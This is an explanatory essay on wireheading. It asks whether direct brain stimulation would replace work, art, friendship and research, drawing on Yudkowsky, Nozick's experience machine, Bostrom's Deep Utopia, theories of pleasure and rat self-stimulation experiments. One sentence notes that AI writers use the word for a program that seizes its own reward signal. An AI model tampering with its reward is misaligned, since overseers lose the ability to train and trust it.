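# Would direct reward stimulation replace the activities people value, and what would that show about why they value them?

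## What is the argument that direct stimulation would replace what we do?

Direct stimulation, popularly called wireheading, is the use of an electrode, a drug or some other means to stimulate the brain's reward system without the activity that normally triggers it. Researchers first did this to rats in the 1950s, and doctors later did it to a few patients. Some people expect that anyone who could get pleasure this way would give up the work, art and company that used to provide it, and they conclude that those things were only a way to get pleasure. Others say they would refuse direct stimulation, and that this shows they care about more than how they feel.

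In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, recounts hearing the futurist Greg Stock argue that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the joy itself. After the talk, Yudkowsky told Stock that such pills were probably possible, but that he would not take them voluntarily. Stock answered that taking the pills would be so much more fun than doing the scientific work that the real thing could not compete. Yudkowsky granted that this was possible too, "so I'll make sure never to take them," and each man seems to have been surprised by the other's attitude.

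Yudkowsky and Stock agreed on a good deal. Yudkowsky did not dispute the chemistry of the pills or their pull, which he treated as a reason to avoid them. By Yudkowsky's account, Stock made a forecast but did not say that scientists had only ever wanted the joy. Using the pills as evidence about human values requires that claim and a few others.

### The argument in five premises

Call the pleasure or satisfaction that an activity normally brings its experiential payoff, and call an imagined device or pill that supplies this payoff alone a stimulation device. The full argument then runs:

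1. A stimulation device can supply an activity's experiential payoff without the activity.
2. People who had the device would stop doing the activity.
3. Whoever would stop valued the activity only for the payoff.
4. This holds for all valued activities, so people ultimately want only experience.
5. What people ultimately want shows what is good for them.

If all five hold, nothing except experience is good for people, and a life of direct stimulation could be as good as any other.

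Jeff Kaufman (2012), in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, gives the usual reasoning for Premise 1, which is a claim about brains and technology. His first reaction to wireheading was that its joy would be worth much less than the joy of music or company. But he reasons that if some brain activity corresponds to the joy he values, then causing that activity directly "should if anything be better", because careful use of current could probably make the pleasure purer and more intense. He pictures wireheading as a kind of retirement, in which people save enough to pay others to look after their bodies and then plug in. His reasoning assumes that such brain activity exists and can be caused directly, which is far from certain. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that a discovery pill could work at all, since the mind would look for the accomplishment and not find it.

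Premise 2 is a prediction about behaviour. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, warn that people with strong enough stimulation may stop taking part in any external activity, including work, reproduction and the care of their own health. They think the technology is very unlikely to cause human extinction by itself but might help a civilization to collapse. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, made a more sweeping prediction in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He wrote that if people could deliberately seize control of their pleasure systems, they could have the pleasure of success without accomplishing anything, and "that would be the end of everything."

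The remark comes from a passage about why this does not normally happen. Pleasure systems tend to satiate, so people get bored with repeating even an activity they enjoyed at first. Minsky thought every learning machine must have some such protection, or it could get stuck doing one thing endlessly. He also thought it fortunate that people find these protections hard to suppress. He therefore accepted something like premises 1 and 2, which he saw as describing a danger, but he did not infer that accomplishment had only ever been a means to pleasure. His evidence for the prediction was informal. He said that people are readily drawn to drugs, meditation, music and even conversation, and that any promise of more than normal pleasure entrances them.

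Premise 2 is also ambiguous, as Yudkowsky's answer to Stock shows. It could mean that people would stop the activity once they had tried the device, or that they would accept the device when first offered it. Yudkowsky can believe that he would stop after trying the device and still be a counterexample to the second reading, because he intends never to try it.

Premise 3 turns the prediction into a claim about values. It relies on the replacement test, which infers why someone values an activity from whether they would drop it once its payoff came from elsewhere. The test works well enough in ordinary cases. If a woman drives to the next town every Saturday to buy bread, and stops the week a bakery opens on her own street, she was presumably driving for the bread. The drive had instrumental value for her, which is the value something has because of what it leads to. Final value is the value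 something has for its own sake. An afternoon with an old friend has final value for most people, who would be puzzled if someone asked what it was for.

A person can value something both for its own sake and as a means to an end. Yudkowsky gives the example of taking ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, where he values being free of pain in both ways. The word "only" therefore makes premise 3 a strong claim. Pleasure might figure in most of a person's decisions, and might even be the most important consideration in all of them, without being the sole consideration in any. Yudkowsky credits this point to a paper by Sober and Wilson. A scientist who left the laboratory for the pills may have loved research for its own sake but been drawn more strongly to the pills.

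Stock's example concerned only science, but premise 4 extends the result to everything people value. The premise is false if people would keep even one activity for its own sake, and caring for others is an obvious candidate. Yudkowsky argues that if people acted only for their own happiness, it would be hard to explain how they could treat anyone else as more than a source of warm feelings.

Premise 5 moves from what people want to what is good for them. Kaufman describes a small child by a fire who points at a coal and says "Want! Want!" Satisfying this strong preference would hurt the child badly. A defender of premise 5 can reply that the child does not ultimately want the coal, only something pretty or interesting that the coal seems to be. That reply may be right, but it means that to infer what is good for people from their choices, one must first work out which of their wants are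 ultimate and which rest on a mistake.

### Two doctrines called hedonism

If premise 4 holds, it establishes something close to psychological hedonism, the claim that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. When a father gets up at three in the morning to comfort a crying baby, a psychological hedonist would say that he ultimately wants to end his own distress or to have the pleasure of seeing the child settle. This is a claim about motives, so whether it is true doesn't depend on what makes a life good.

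Premise 5 leads to hedonism about well-being, the claim that only pleasure and pain ultimately make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Suppose a woman's colleagues despise her work but always praise it to her face, and she never finds out or suffers for it. A hedonist about well-being has to say that their contempt made her life no worse. Whether she would have wanted their sincere respect is a separate question.

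A person can accept hedonism about well-being and reject psychological hedonism. Kaufman's essay imagines a society where most people take up wireheading at thirty and a few refuse. If happiness is what matters, he notes, it might be right to stimulate the holdouts against their will, since years of real happiness would outweigh the harm of the force. He finds this conclusion repellent but cannot find a reason to discount the pleasure, and he ends undecided. The holdouts plainly want something other than pleasure, so psychological hedonism is false of them, but hedonism about well-being would still count the stimulation as good for them.

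Premise 4 also refers to experience, while both doctrines refer to pleasure. Someone might want only experiences and still want some that are sad or frightening. The philosopher Robert Nozick defines pleasure broadly enough to remove most of this difference. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he counts as pleasurable any feeling that a person desires at least partly for its own felt qualities, and he accepts the awkward result that a masochist's pain is then a pleasure. On a narrower definition, a person could want nothing beyond their own experience without being a hedonist of either kind.

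### The mirror argument

Nozick is better known for arguing the other way, that people's refusal of such stimulation shows they value other things for their own sake. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined an experience machine that could give its user any experience. Neuropsychologists would stimulate the user's brain so that he seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while he floated in a tank with electrodes attached to his head. He could choose his next two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose again. While in the tank, he would not know he was there. Nozick expected most readers to decline, and concluded that "something matters to us in addition to experience". He suggested that this includes doing things and being a certain kind of person.

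In the same form as before, the argument is:

1. An experience machine can supply the whole experience of an activity without the activity.
2. People who could have the machine would refuse it.
3. Whoever would refuse values something besides experience.
4. So experience is not all that people ultimately want.
5. What people ultimately want shows what is good for them, so experience is not all that makes a life go well.

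The fourth step is easier to establish in the mirror argument. Showing that people want only experience requires going through everything they value, while a single counterexample is enough to show that they also want something else. The mirror argument also applies to each person separately, so Yudkowsky's refusal could reveal something about him even if every other scientist took the pills.

The third step is more open to objection. People may refuse to plug in because they distrust the machine, or because of status quo bias, a preference for an option because it is the current one. Nozick tried to rule out some motives like these by stipulation. In 1974 he let everyone else plug in too, so that nobody would need to stay behind to look after others. In 1989 he had friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and he erased the user's memory of having entered.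 A reader can accept all these stipulations and still feel uneasy about the tank. Nozick was also suspicious of some decisions to accept. He asked people who would plug in to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse, and whether they had then changed their minds because of a theory that only experience could matter.

Nozick did not rely on the fifth step as it stands. By 1989 he was saying that connection with reality "is important whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it is important. On that view, a refusal is a sign that people have recognised a value that does not depend on their wanting it.

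The mirror argument is also consistent with the view that activities have no value unless someone experiences them. Yudkowsky says he would not value a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever sees them. In his view, the value of a scientific discovery requires both a real discovery, which the pills don't provide, and a person who enjoys it, which the closed room lacks.

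### Why a stimulation device is not an experience machine

Someone using a stimulation device feels the pleasure but has no experience of doing anything. Someone in an experience machine has the experience of writing a novel, believes the novel is real, and enjoys it partly because of that belief. Stock's pill does not fit clearly into either category, because it is hard to imagine joy at a discovery without some thought of having discovered something.

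This difference limits what a choice about one device can show about the other. A mountaineer might refuse the stimulation device because it would give her no view from the ridge, no fear and nothing to remember afterwards. These are all experiences, so her refusal is evidence that she wants more than a pleasant feeling, but she may still want only experience. Testing that requires offering her the experience machine, which can simulate mountains. If she accepts, she shows that she can do without real mountains. But she has also chosen a simulated expedition when the machine could presumably have given her plain bliss, so her choice hardly suggests that climbing was a means to a pleasant feeling.

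The machine also raises objections that a simple pill does not. It deceives its user for years at a time, and in Nozick's later version the question is whether to enter for the rest of one's life. Nozick said he had not ruled out shorter visits, which might be pleasant or even instructive. A person could take a pleasure pill on a Saturday evening without forming any false beliefs and be back at work on Monday. Yudkowsky refuses both, though other people may well accept one and refuse the other. Life as "a pleasure center in a vat" does not appeal to him, and he would not enter a holodeck, the simulated world of *Star Trek*, even if he could take a pill to forget that he had done so.

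The evidence about the two devices also differs. Rats and patients have had electrodes, which resemble the stimulation device. Nobody has used an experience machine, so the evidence about it consists of what people say they would choose. How much a rat wants current is little evidence of whether a novelist would accept a perfect illusion of writing, and a student who rejects Nozick's experience machine may not know what she would do with a button that felt wonderful.

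### Where the idea and the word came from

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University discovered that rats would work for an electric current delivered to certain parts of the brain. Fiction writers later applied the finding to people. Larry Niven published his novella "The Organleggers" in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969, and the *SF Encyclopedia* records that it reappeared in a collection that year under the title "Death by Ecstasy".

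In Niven's *Death by Ecstasy*, set in 2123, the police find an asteroid miner, Owen Jennison, dead and grinning in an armchair in a Los Angeles apartment. A cord runs from a wall socket to a cylinder in the top of his head. The cylinder is a "droud", a transformer for people addicted to electric current in the brain, and Jennison has starved to death while using it. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) explains that people in Niven's world who get a droud know they will become addicted, and so have only themselves to blame. Jennison's old friend, the detective Gil Hamilton, cannot believe that he would have chosen such a death, and he is right. Someone wanted Jennison dead and had wired him up so that he could not escape. The story is therefore a poor illustration of premise 2, because Jennison starved under the current without ever preferring it to mining asteroids.

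Other fiction of the period comes closer to Nozick's machine. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the Strugatsky brothers' novel *The Final Circle of Paradise*, in which people can build an electronic drug from an ordinary radio. It produces hallucinations so pleasant and realistic that users do not want to come back, and they die of exhaustion.

Niven's novella is often credited with the word "wirehead", although the term in its opening pages is "current addict". The Larry Niven Wiki lists "wirehead" as the name for such addicts in his fiction, and refers to the book *Flatlander* and the novel *The Ringworld Engineers*. The Jargon File, a dictionary of hackers' slang, defines "wirehead" as a hardware hacker or an expert in local networks, and gives its probable origin as science-fiction slang for someone addicted to electrical brain stimulation. Turchin and Denkenberger treat "wireheading" as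 a short description of the rat experiments, but the fictional origin has better support. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed the word for a program that takes control of its own reward signal, which strengthens whatever behaviour came before it.

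## Which activities have a pleasure that could be supplied without them?

Premise 1 holds that a stimulation device could supply the pleasure of an activity without the activity. A warm bath is an easy case, because if current in the right part of the brain produced the same feeling of warmth and ease, the water would add nothing to the pleasure. A mother who reads that her daughter has passed an exam is also pleased, but her pleasure depends on believing the news and would end if she learned that the school had written to the wrong family.

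The philosopher Fred Feldman calls the bather's pleasure sensory and the mother's attitudinal. Bramble's *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being* quotes his definitions. A sensory pleasure is a feeling or sensation. Attitudinal pleasure is a propositional attitude, a state of mind directed at something being the case, like belief or hope. A person has it when "enjoying, or taking pleasure in, or delighting in, something".

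Feldman thinks attitudinal pleasure is the more basic of the two. According to a review of his book *Pleasure and the Good Life*, he holds that the warmth of the bath is a pleasure only because the bather takes attitudinal pleasure in feeling it. If he is right, a device that copied the warmth would also have to make its user pleased about it, which might not be hard. The mother's pleasure would be harder to supply because it is about her daughter. A device in the mother's head can't change the exam result and can only give her a false belief about it.

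A change of belief can spoil a pleasure even when everything else is as expected. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he found the flag that Roald Amundsen had planted a month earlier. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a 2025 guest essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman recalls how devastated the explorer was to reach this "awful place" and to do so "without the reward of priority".

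Pleasure may depend less on belief than these examples suggest. Skidelsky, in *Happiness, Pleasure and Belief*, argues against Feldman that being happy about something implies believing it is so, but taking pleasure in it does not. On this view, a clerk on a bus can take pleasure in the thought of winning a Nobel prize, but he can't be happy about having won one unless he believes he has.

### One feeling or many

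How much a device could copy also depends on what pleasures have in common. If every pleasure contains the same feeling in different amounts, an engineer only has to find that feeling and increase it. Feldman thinks there is no such feeling. He compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a cold beer on a hot day, and finds almost nothing they share. Feldman (1997) concludes in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* that if hedonism were the view that only this one feeling is good, it would imply that "nothing intrinsically good has ever happened".

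Bramble disagrees. He argues that people are bad at observing their own experience and could easily miss a feeling that pleasant experiences share if it came in tiny amounts scattered through each one. Sunbathing and drinking beer might then produce the same feeling in different patterns.

Other philosophers compare pleasure to loudness, which nobody can hear without hearing a sound. Broi, in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, points out that these theories have different implications for what is possible. If pleasure is a separate feeling, it could occur alone, and a device might supply it without any other experience. If pleasure resembles loudness, the device would have to supply some other experience for the pleasure to belong to. Broi doubts that introspection can decide the matter, because it shows people what their experience is like, not what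 it could have been like. Failing to find a separate feeling of pleasure doesn't prove much either, since people can't always separate the parts of an experience by paying attention, as with the taste and smell that make up the flavour of a strawberry.

Premise 1 could be true of some pleasures on either theory. Bramble thinks that orgasm and the euphoria of "just plain feeling good" are pure pleasure, with no underlying neutral sensation. The review of Feldman's book adds that psychologists regard moods as often having no object, and most people have woken up cheerful about nothing in particular. Since brains already produce good feelings that aren't about anything, a device could presumably trigger such feelings. Whether the electrodes tried so far give pleasure or only an urge to continue is a separate question.

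Even attitudinal pleasure probably has a part that a device could copy. Mason (2007) argues against Feldman that it is implausible that pleasure needs no feeling. The mother's pleasure may therefore include a warm feeling that electrical stimulation could reproduce, as well as a thought about her daughter that stimulation could not make true.

### The dilemma of the discovery pill

Greg Stock's pill has to supply the joy of scientific discovery, which is pleasure in having found something out. Suppose a biologist takes the pill without having discovered anything. If it doesn't change her beliefs, she feels marvellous but knows that she has found nothing. Her euphoria might be stronger than the joy of discovery, but it isn't joy at a discovery, just as waking up cheerful isn't the same as being glad that your daughter passed an exam.

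Suppose instead that the pill also makes her believe she has found the cause of a disease. Now she can have the joy, but the pill has become a small experience machine. She will want to write the result down, show it to colleagues and repeat the experiment. Unless the pill can sustain the illusion through all of that, she may soon stop believing it.

A commenter on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* mentions drugs that induce a sense of major discovery, which disappears when the drug wears off, and ideas that people scribble down late at night and find worthless in the morning. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that people can believe they have made a discovery, and feel the joy of it, for an hour or two without discovering anything.

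The commenter also mentions déjà vu, which suggests a version of the pill between the other two. In déjà vu, people feel that they have been somewhere before, often while knowing that they haven't. A pill might similarly give the biologist the feeling of having discovered something without making her believe that she had. Or it might make the thought of a discovery vivid enough to enjoy, as the clerk enjoys his Nobel prize. Either would come closer to the joy of discovery than plain euphoria does. Nobody knows how much of that joy she would still feel if she knew it came from a pill.

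A hedonist can reply that general euphoria may be better than the pleasure of a particular activity. Stock's pills could be more fun than research, even if the fun is of a different kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this possibility seriously. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, he says that raw pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing" in a good future, and that people who look down on it might change their minds after trying some.

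Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* describes someone walking through the woods at sunrise with the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement Einstein felt when he first glimpsed relativity. The walker has no new baby and no new theory, so if those feelings depend on having them, she can't feel exactly the same joys. But a similarly strong feeling about the trees might be well worth having.

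This reply weakens the larger argument. The woman stopped driving to the next town for bread because she could get the same bread on her own street. If a swimming pool had opened there instead, and she had started spending her Saturdays at it, nobody would conclude that she had been driving for a swim. Likewise, if a biologist leaves the laboratory for a euphoria unlike anything she got from research, that doesn't show she had been doing research for that euphoria.

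Bramble also raises a doubt from within hedonism, suggesting that a pleasure which exactly repeats earlier ones may add little or nothing to how well a whole life goes, even if it feels just as good each time. Rewatching the same silly sitcom seems to him a waste of time, however much one laughs. The pleasures of learning, by contrast, vary with what one has learned and how it fits with what one already knew. If Bramble is right, a device that gave the same euphoria every day would soon add very little, and its makers would have to make its pleasures as varied as those of the activities it replaced. A traditional hedonist, who counts only the intensity and duration of pleasure, would not accept this.

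### Shortcuts to the pleasure and shortcuts to the result

People also do things for their results. A device might give a cook all the pleasure of making dinner, but it would not feed her family, so she would still have a reason to cook. To learn whether she also values cooking for its own sake, we have to imagine that someone or something else makes the dinner.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world where the pleasure of almost everything people do could be supplied without doing it. He calls this world "post-instrumental" because machines can achieve nearly any result better than people can. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". Under "deep redundancy", people would not need to make an effort even for their own benefit. Tiny robots could condition their muscles while they slept, and machines could edit knowledge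 into their brains without study. According to *A Solved World* in Arena Magazine, Bostrom finds that many activities people consider valuable in themselves lose their appeal once people's efforts no longer help.

Bostrom's shortcuts and Stock's pills threaten different activities. Eating something delicious has hardly any further result that a machine could achieve for the eater, and The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* reports that Bostrom expects people to go on enjoying it. Yet the pleasure of eating is among the easiest for a device to copy. By contrast, a machine could deliver the results of research, but the joy is hard to supply unless the researcher makes a discovery or falsely believes they have made one.

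Bostrom is fairly hopeful about what would survive. The Independent reports that he proposes "five rings of defence" against futility, and he gives much the same list in the podcast. The first two are pleasure and rich experience, such as the contemplation of beauty. The next two are activity and artificial purpose, which people create by setting themselves goals for the sake of pursuing them. The last is what he calls sociocultural entanglement, the reasons for acting that come from other people and from shared traditions. A machine could deliver pleasure and rich experience to someone lying still, but the other three require people to do something. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how to weigh these goods, which leaves it unclear whether beauty and pleasure would make up for lost purpose.

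### Sweets, sex and exercise

Sweets come closest to fitting premise 1. Yudkowsky thinks it would make no sense to value ice cream apart from anyone eating it, and a man eating toffee alone presumably wants the taste. A device that copied the taste and the pleasure would leave out only the sugar, which he might prefer. But it could not copy the connection some sweets have with other people. A boy may finish a dry slice of birthday cake because his grandmother baked it, and a better taste from a device would give him no reason to leave it.

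If Bramble is right that orgasm is pure pleasure, a device could presumably copy that too. But people also enjoy being desired by a partner, and that pleasure depends on believing the desire is real. Yudkowsky says he would be disturbed if people in simulated worlds fell in love with "mindless wallpaper", even if they never learned the truth. Many couples also want closeness or a baby. People have always been able to orgasm alone, yet they still go to great trouble to find partners.

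Exercise can give two different pleasures. The review of Feldman's book recounts the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's point that someone out riding may not enjoy the exercise and yet be pleased to be getting it. A device could copy the glow that follows a run, but it could not give a runner the satisfaction of having run ten kilometres unless it deceived him. He would still have his health as a reason to run, unless Bostrom's tiny robots maintained it for him. If he kept running with both the device and the robots available, it would be because he wanted to run, or to have run, and his ten kilometres would have become something like a game.

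### Chess and other games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits says that a game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid more efficient ways of reaching that goal, and players accept them because doing so makes the game possible. Lederman quotes Suits's short version, "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Bostrom gives the example of a golfer who could place the ball in each of the eighteen holes by hand, but has made it part of her goal to use only a club. A chess player could likewise arrange the pieces into a checkmate in a few seconds, but would have achieved nothing.

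Suits thought games would matter most if nobody needed to work. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, he defines prudence as a readiness to give up good things only when necessary to get better ones, and says the ideal of prudence is "its own extinction". On this view, work is never worth doing for its own sake. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) concludes that once machines can do everything, even building a house, hunting for food and doing science become games by default, because anyone who does them is choosing the harder way.

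Suits's account explains why nobody can have a game without its obstacles. A player who skips them by placing the ball by hand reaches the goal but isn't playing. A stimulation device would instead supply the fun of playing, and someone who accepted the obstacles only for that fun would have no reason to refuse it. Suits's account doesn't settle whether people play for the fun or because they want to overcome the obstacles themselves.

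A device could copy the excitement of a close game of chess. The pleasure of having beaten a strong opponent depends on the player believing they won, so supplying it raises the same dilemma as the discovery pill. Chess also gives people an evening with a friend and a reason to learn.

Chess players already live with one of Bostrom's shortcuts, since computers play better than any human. Lederman observes that chess has never been more popular, more than twenty years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But the Go champion Lee Sedol retired after losing to a Google program, and said that even if he became number one there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". Both reactions make sense if players want different things. A club player can still enjoy a game against someone of her own strength, but Lee seems to have wanted to be the best player, human or computer.

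### Research

Lederman grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well, but he now doubts it. He thinks a discovery matters for what it brings about, which includes the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself and any practical problem it solves. His example is Alexander Fleming, whose discovery of penicillin saved thousands or perhaps millions of lives. Lederman argues that if we learned an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life had been worse.

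On that account, Stock's pill could at best replace part of what makes research worthwhile. The biologist would have her joy, or something like it, but she would understand nothing new and no patient would be better off. Lederman can therefore object to scientists giving up research for the pill even though, unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't think discovery has value of its own. His objection is much weaker in Bostrom's world, where machines find the cures and explain them to anyone curious. If people there also had a pill that supplied the joy, very little on Lederman's list would still require humans to do research.

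The Fleming example doesn't quite show that only consequences matter. The alien keeps Fleming from being first, but Fleming still finds out for himself what the mould can do. A fairer test would have him copy the recipe from the alien's notebook and save just as many people. Some readers will feel that this Fleming has missed something, and if they are right, finding things out has some value beyond its results.

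Lederman also thinks that working to meet other people's needs is good in itself, and that understanding certain truths may be too, even for someone who wasn't the first to discover them. He expects to grieve if machines take over discovery, because he was "trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it". He attributes this to his upbringing, and hopes that people may come to value "the sport of understanding with our own brains", as they still value running races long after domesticating the horse.

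Jason Polak, a reader of the essay, objected that spectators want to see a human jump, but people want art and other intellectual work for the finished product. Lederman answered that people might change what they value in such work. If they did, research would become a game in Suits's sense, and the same question would arise about whether the players were playing for fun.

### Friendship and raising a child

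A device could copy some or all of the warmth of an evening with a friend. Bramble thinks friendship feels different with each friend, because each person is unique, so a generic feeling of warmth would leave out a good deal. It would also leave out the friend's affection, which most people want to be real. An AI companion comes closer because it can hold a conversation. Spencer Greenberg, the host of the podcast, told Bostrom that talking to an AI without inner experience would lose much of its meaning for him. Bostrom replied that people might stop thinking about whether AI companions have inner experience once they were used to them, and he wondered whether the preference for real people was just a habit of older generations.

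Friends also give each other reasons to act that no shortcut can remove. In Bostrom's example, A wants B to have what B wants, and B wants A to do something himself, so A has to do it himself. In Greenberg's example, a machine might write a very good wedding speech, and the couple might still be disappointed that their friend had put no thought into it. They would be no happier if the friend had taken a pill to feel as though he had given it thought.

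The pleasures of raising a child are largely attitudinal, like the mother's pleasure at the exam result. Broi quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's list of very different pleasures, which includes "knowing that one's child is happy". A device might supply the feeling that goes with this knowledge, but it can't make the child happy. A father who got his joy from a device and stopped looking after his daughter would have given up most of what he wanted.

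Bostrom's shortcut is more troubling because a machine would look after the child. Lederman recounts the argument in *Deep Utopia* that a robot could teach a child to read with unfailing patience, so a parent who sometimes snaps would be selfish to interfere. He isn't sure that Bostrom is right. He says that some of the needs people meet for each other are small, and that the value they get from helping may outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better. Bostrom's own example of A and B also applies here. If a small girl wants her father to read her the story, a robot can't satisfy that wish for him, even if it reads better.

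## Do animals give up food and company for direct reward?

If Premise 2 is true, anyone with a stimulation device would stop doing whatever used to provide the payoff. No scientist has had a pill like Stock's, but experimenters have given rats a choice between electrical stimulation of their brains and food or water. In more recent experiments, animals have chosen between a drug and something else they like, such as a sweet drink or another rat's company.

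James Olds and Peter Milner noticed the effect of the current before their rats had a bar to press. According to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series about landmark papers on eating and drinking, a rat tended to return to the corner of a table where Olds had switched on the current. When he changed the spot, the rat's preference moved with it. To persuade specialists in learning, they then used a Skinner box, in which an animal earns a reward by pressing a bar. Milner built the box because their laboratory did not have one. Their 1954 paper presents the bar-pressing results.

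In later experiments, rats worked very hard for the current. Shizgal's late-1990s review, *On the neural computation of utility*, mentions rats that ran uphill while leaping over hurdles and rats that crossed an electrified grid. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a deep brain region that helps control hunger and thirst, pressed for the current until they were exhausted. Rats with electrodes in the telencephalon, the uppermost part of the brain, slowed sharply after four to eight hours.

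However, a rat alone in a box with one lever has little else to do. Its pressing shows that it wants the current, but experimenters have to offer it an alternative to find out what it would give up.

### The rats that starved

In the best-known story about these experiments, a rat presses its lever until it starves, even though it could have eaten. The story comes mainly from Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment on hungry rats, reported in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965). According to Shizgal's summary of this experiment and a later study, rats that could get brief, intense bursts of current at any time kept working for them and missed their only opportunity to eat that day.

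Popular accounts of rats starving themselves for brain stimulation tend to leave out the feeding schedule. A rat with food in its cage all day can put off a meal for an hour and eat later, but a rat that can eat only during one limited period each day must leave the current then or go hungry until the next day. Frank, Pritchard and Stutz compared the two schedules in 1981 and reported that rats which had deprived themselves of food under limited access did not do so when access was continuous. The popular accounts are therefore true of some hungry rats with intense current and one chance a day to eat, but not of rats in general.

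The current itself does not permanently stop rats from eating, either. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes rats that received constant current for up to six weeks in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that many self-stimulation experiments target. The rats lost weight at first, but stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained weight while the current was still on. The researchers controlled the current, and the rats never had to choose between it and a meal, so the results do not justify the researchers' claim to have refuted the old belief that the reward of stimulation outweighs the need to eat.

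A rat's choice can also depend on whether it has just received current. Shizgal describes two experiments, from 1964 and 1982, in which thirsty rats chose between current and water. The rats chose current if they had just been given a free burst of it, and water if they had not. A rat that presses a lever all day has nearly always just had a burst, which may help explain why it misses its meal. In another experiment, however, rats preferred current to water even after a long time without drinking.

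The thirsty rats show that an animal can choose differently just after stimulation than it would a little later. But their choice of water was not like Yudkowsky's refusal ever to start on Stock's pills, because the rats had all tried the current before.

### Does the current copy the reward of eating?

Shizgal and his colleague Kent Conover offered rats a choice between current and a sugar solution. When the current was fairly weak, the rats chose the sugar, even though they had worked quite hard for the same current when no sugar was available. When the current was strong enough, they chose only the current. In another experiment, five of six rats preferred current and sugar together to the current alone. The rats seemed to measure both rewards on one scale and add them.

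But changes in the rats' bodies affected the two rewards differently. After the experimenters depleted the rats of sodium, salty water became much more attractive, but the current did not. When a lot of sugar solution built up in the gut, the rats wanted sugar much less and sometimes avoided it, while the current lost little or none of its appeal.

Shizgal concludes that the electrode acts on a part of the brain that estimates how valuable something is, at a stage after hunger or a need for salt has affected the estimate. He thinks the rat knows that the lever delivers something valuable but cannot tell what it is, which leaves open whether the rat also feels pleasure.

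If Shizgal is right, this kind of electrode does not meet the condition in premise 1, because it does not supply the particular payoff of eating sugar. That payoff should fade as the rat fills up. A rat that leaves its food for the current is like the bread buyer who takes up swimming instead. The rat's choice shows that the current attracted it more strongly at that moment, but not that it had been eating to get what the current provides.

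### Substitutes, complements and independent goods

Economists call two goods substitutes if people turn to one when the other becomes relatively expensive, as they might buy tangerines when the price of oranges rises. Goods are complements if people want them together in a fairly fixed proportion, like pasta and pasta sauce. They are independent if the price of one hardly affects what people spend on the other, as with toothpaste and socks. Green and Freed (1993), in *The Substitutability of Reinforcers*, treat these relationships as points on a continuum.

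*A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (Kearns, 2025) explains how researchers apply this to rats, for which the price of a reward is the number of lever presses it requires. Researchers use a compensated price change, in which they alter the relative prices and adjust the rat's budget of lever presses so that it can still get what it got before. If they only raised one price, the rat would also be poorer and might take less of everything, so the test would not isolate the effect of relative prices.

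Suppose a rat has 360 presses to spend, and a burst of current and a food pellet cost 12 presses each. It buys 15 of each. The experimenter then cuts the price of current to 6 presses and raises the price of food to 24. The old purchases would now cost 90 presses for the current and 360 for the food, so the experimenter raises the budget to 450. What the rat does next shows how the goods are related:

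- If it buys 15 of each again, they are complements. It now spends 80% of its presses on food, up from half.
- If it still divides its presses equally, they are independent, and it gets about 37 bursts and 9 pellets.
- If it spends more than half its presses on current, they are substitutes. In the extreme case it buys 75 bursts and no food.

Green and Rachlin (1991), in *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, varied relative prices in this way. Their rats pressed two levers, each of which delivered current, food or water. Food and water were poor substitutes for each other, as one would expect, since dry food doesn't relieve thirst. But current was a good substitute for both. The rats traded current for food or water about as readily as they traded current from one lever for the same current from the other.

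This result supports premise 2 less strongly than it appears to, because the rats were adjusting how much of each reward they earned in a session. Taking fewer pellets when each one requires more lever presses doesn't show that an animal would give up eating. Shizgal also points out that the experiment used an open economy, in which the rats could also get food outside the session, rather than a closed economy, in which the lever is the only source.

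Rats' demand for food depends heavily on whether they can also get it outside the session. When they have to earn all their food in the session, they press more as each reward requires more presses, and so keep their intake fairly steady. Economists call this inelastic demand. Demand for current is elastic even when the lever is the only source, so rats take much less of it as the required presses increase. Shizgal cites Hursh and Natelson's 1981 demonstration of this contrast. A rat may therefore neglect food for intense current that takes few presses to earn, but give up the current before the food when both require many presses.

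### Five hungry rats and a sugar pellet

A direct comparison of current and food has also produced the opposite result. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, mainly tested whether current would be a more convenient reward than sugar in laboratory tasks. In one respect it was. Rats working for pellets soon slowed down, apparently because they were filling up, while rats working for current kept much the same pace for the whole session.

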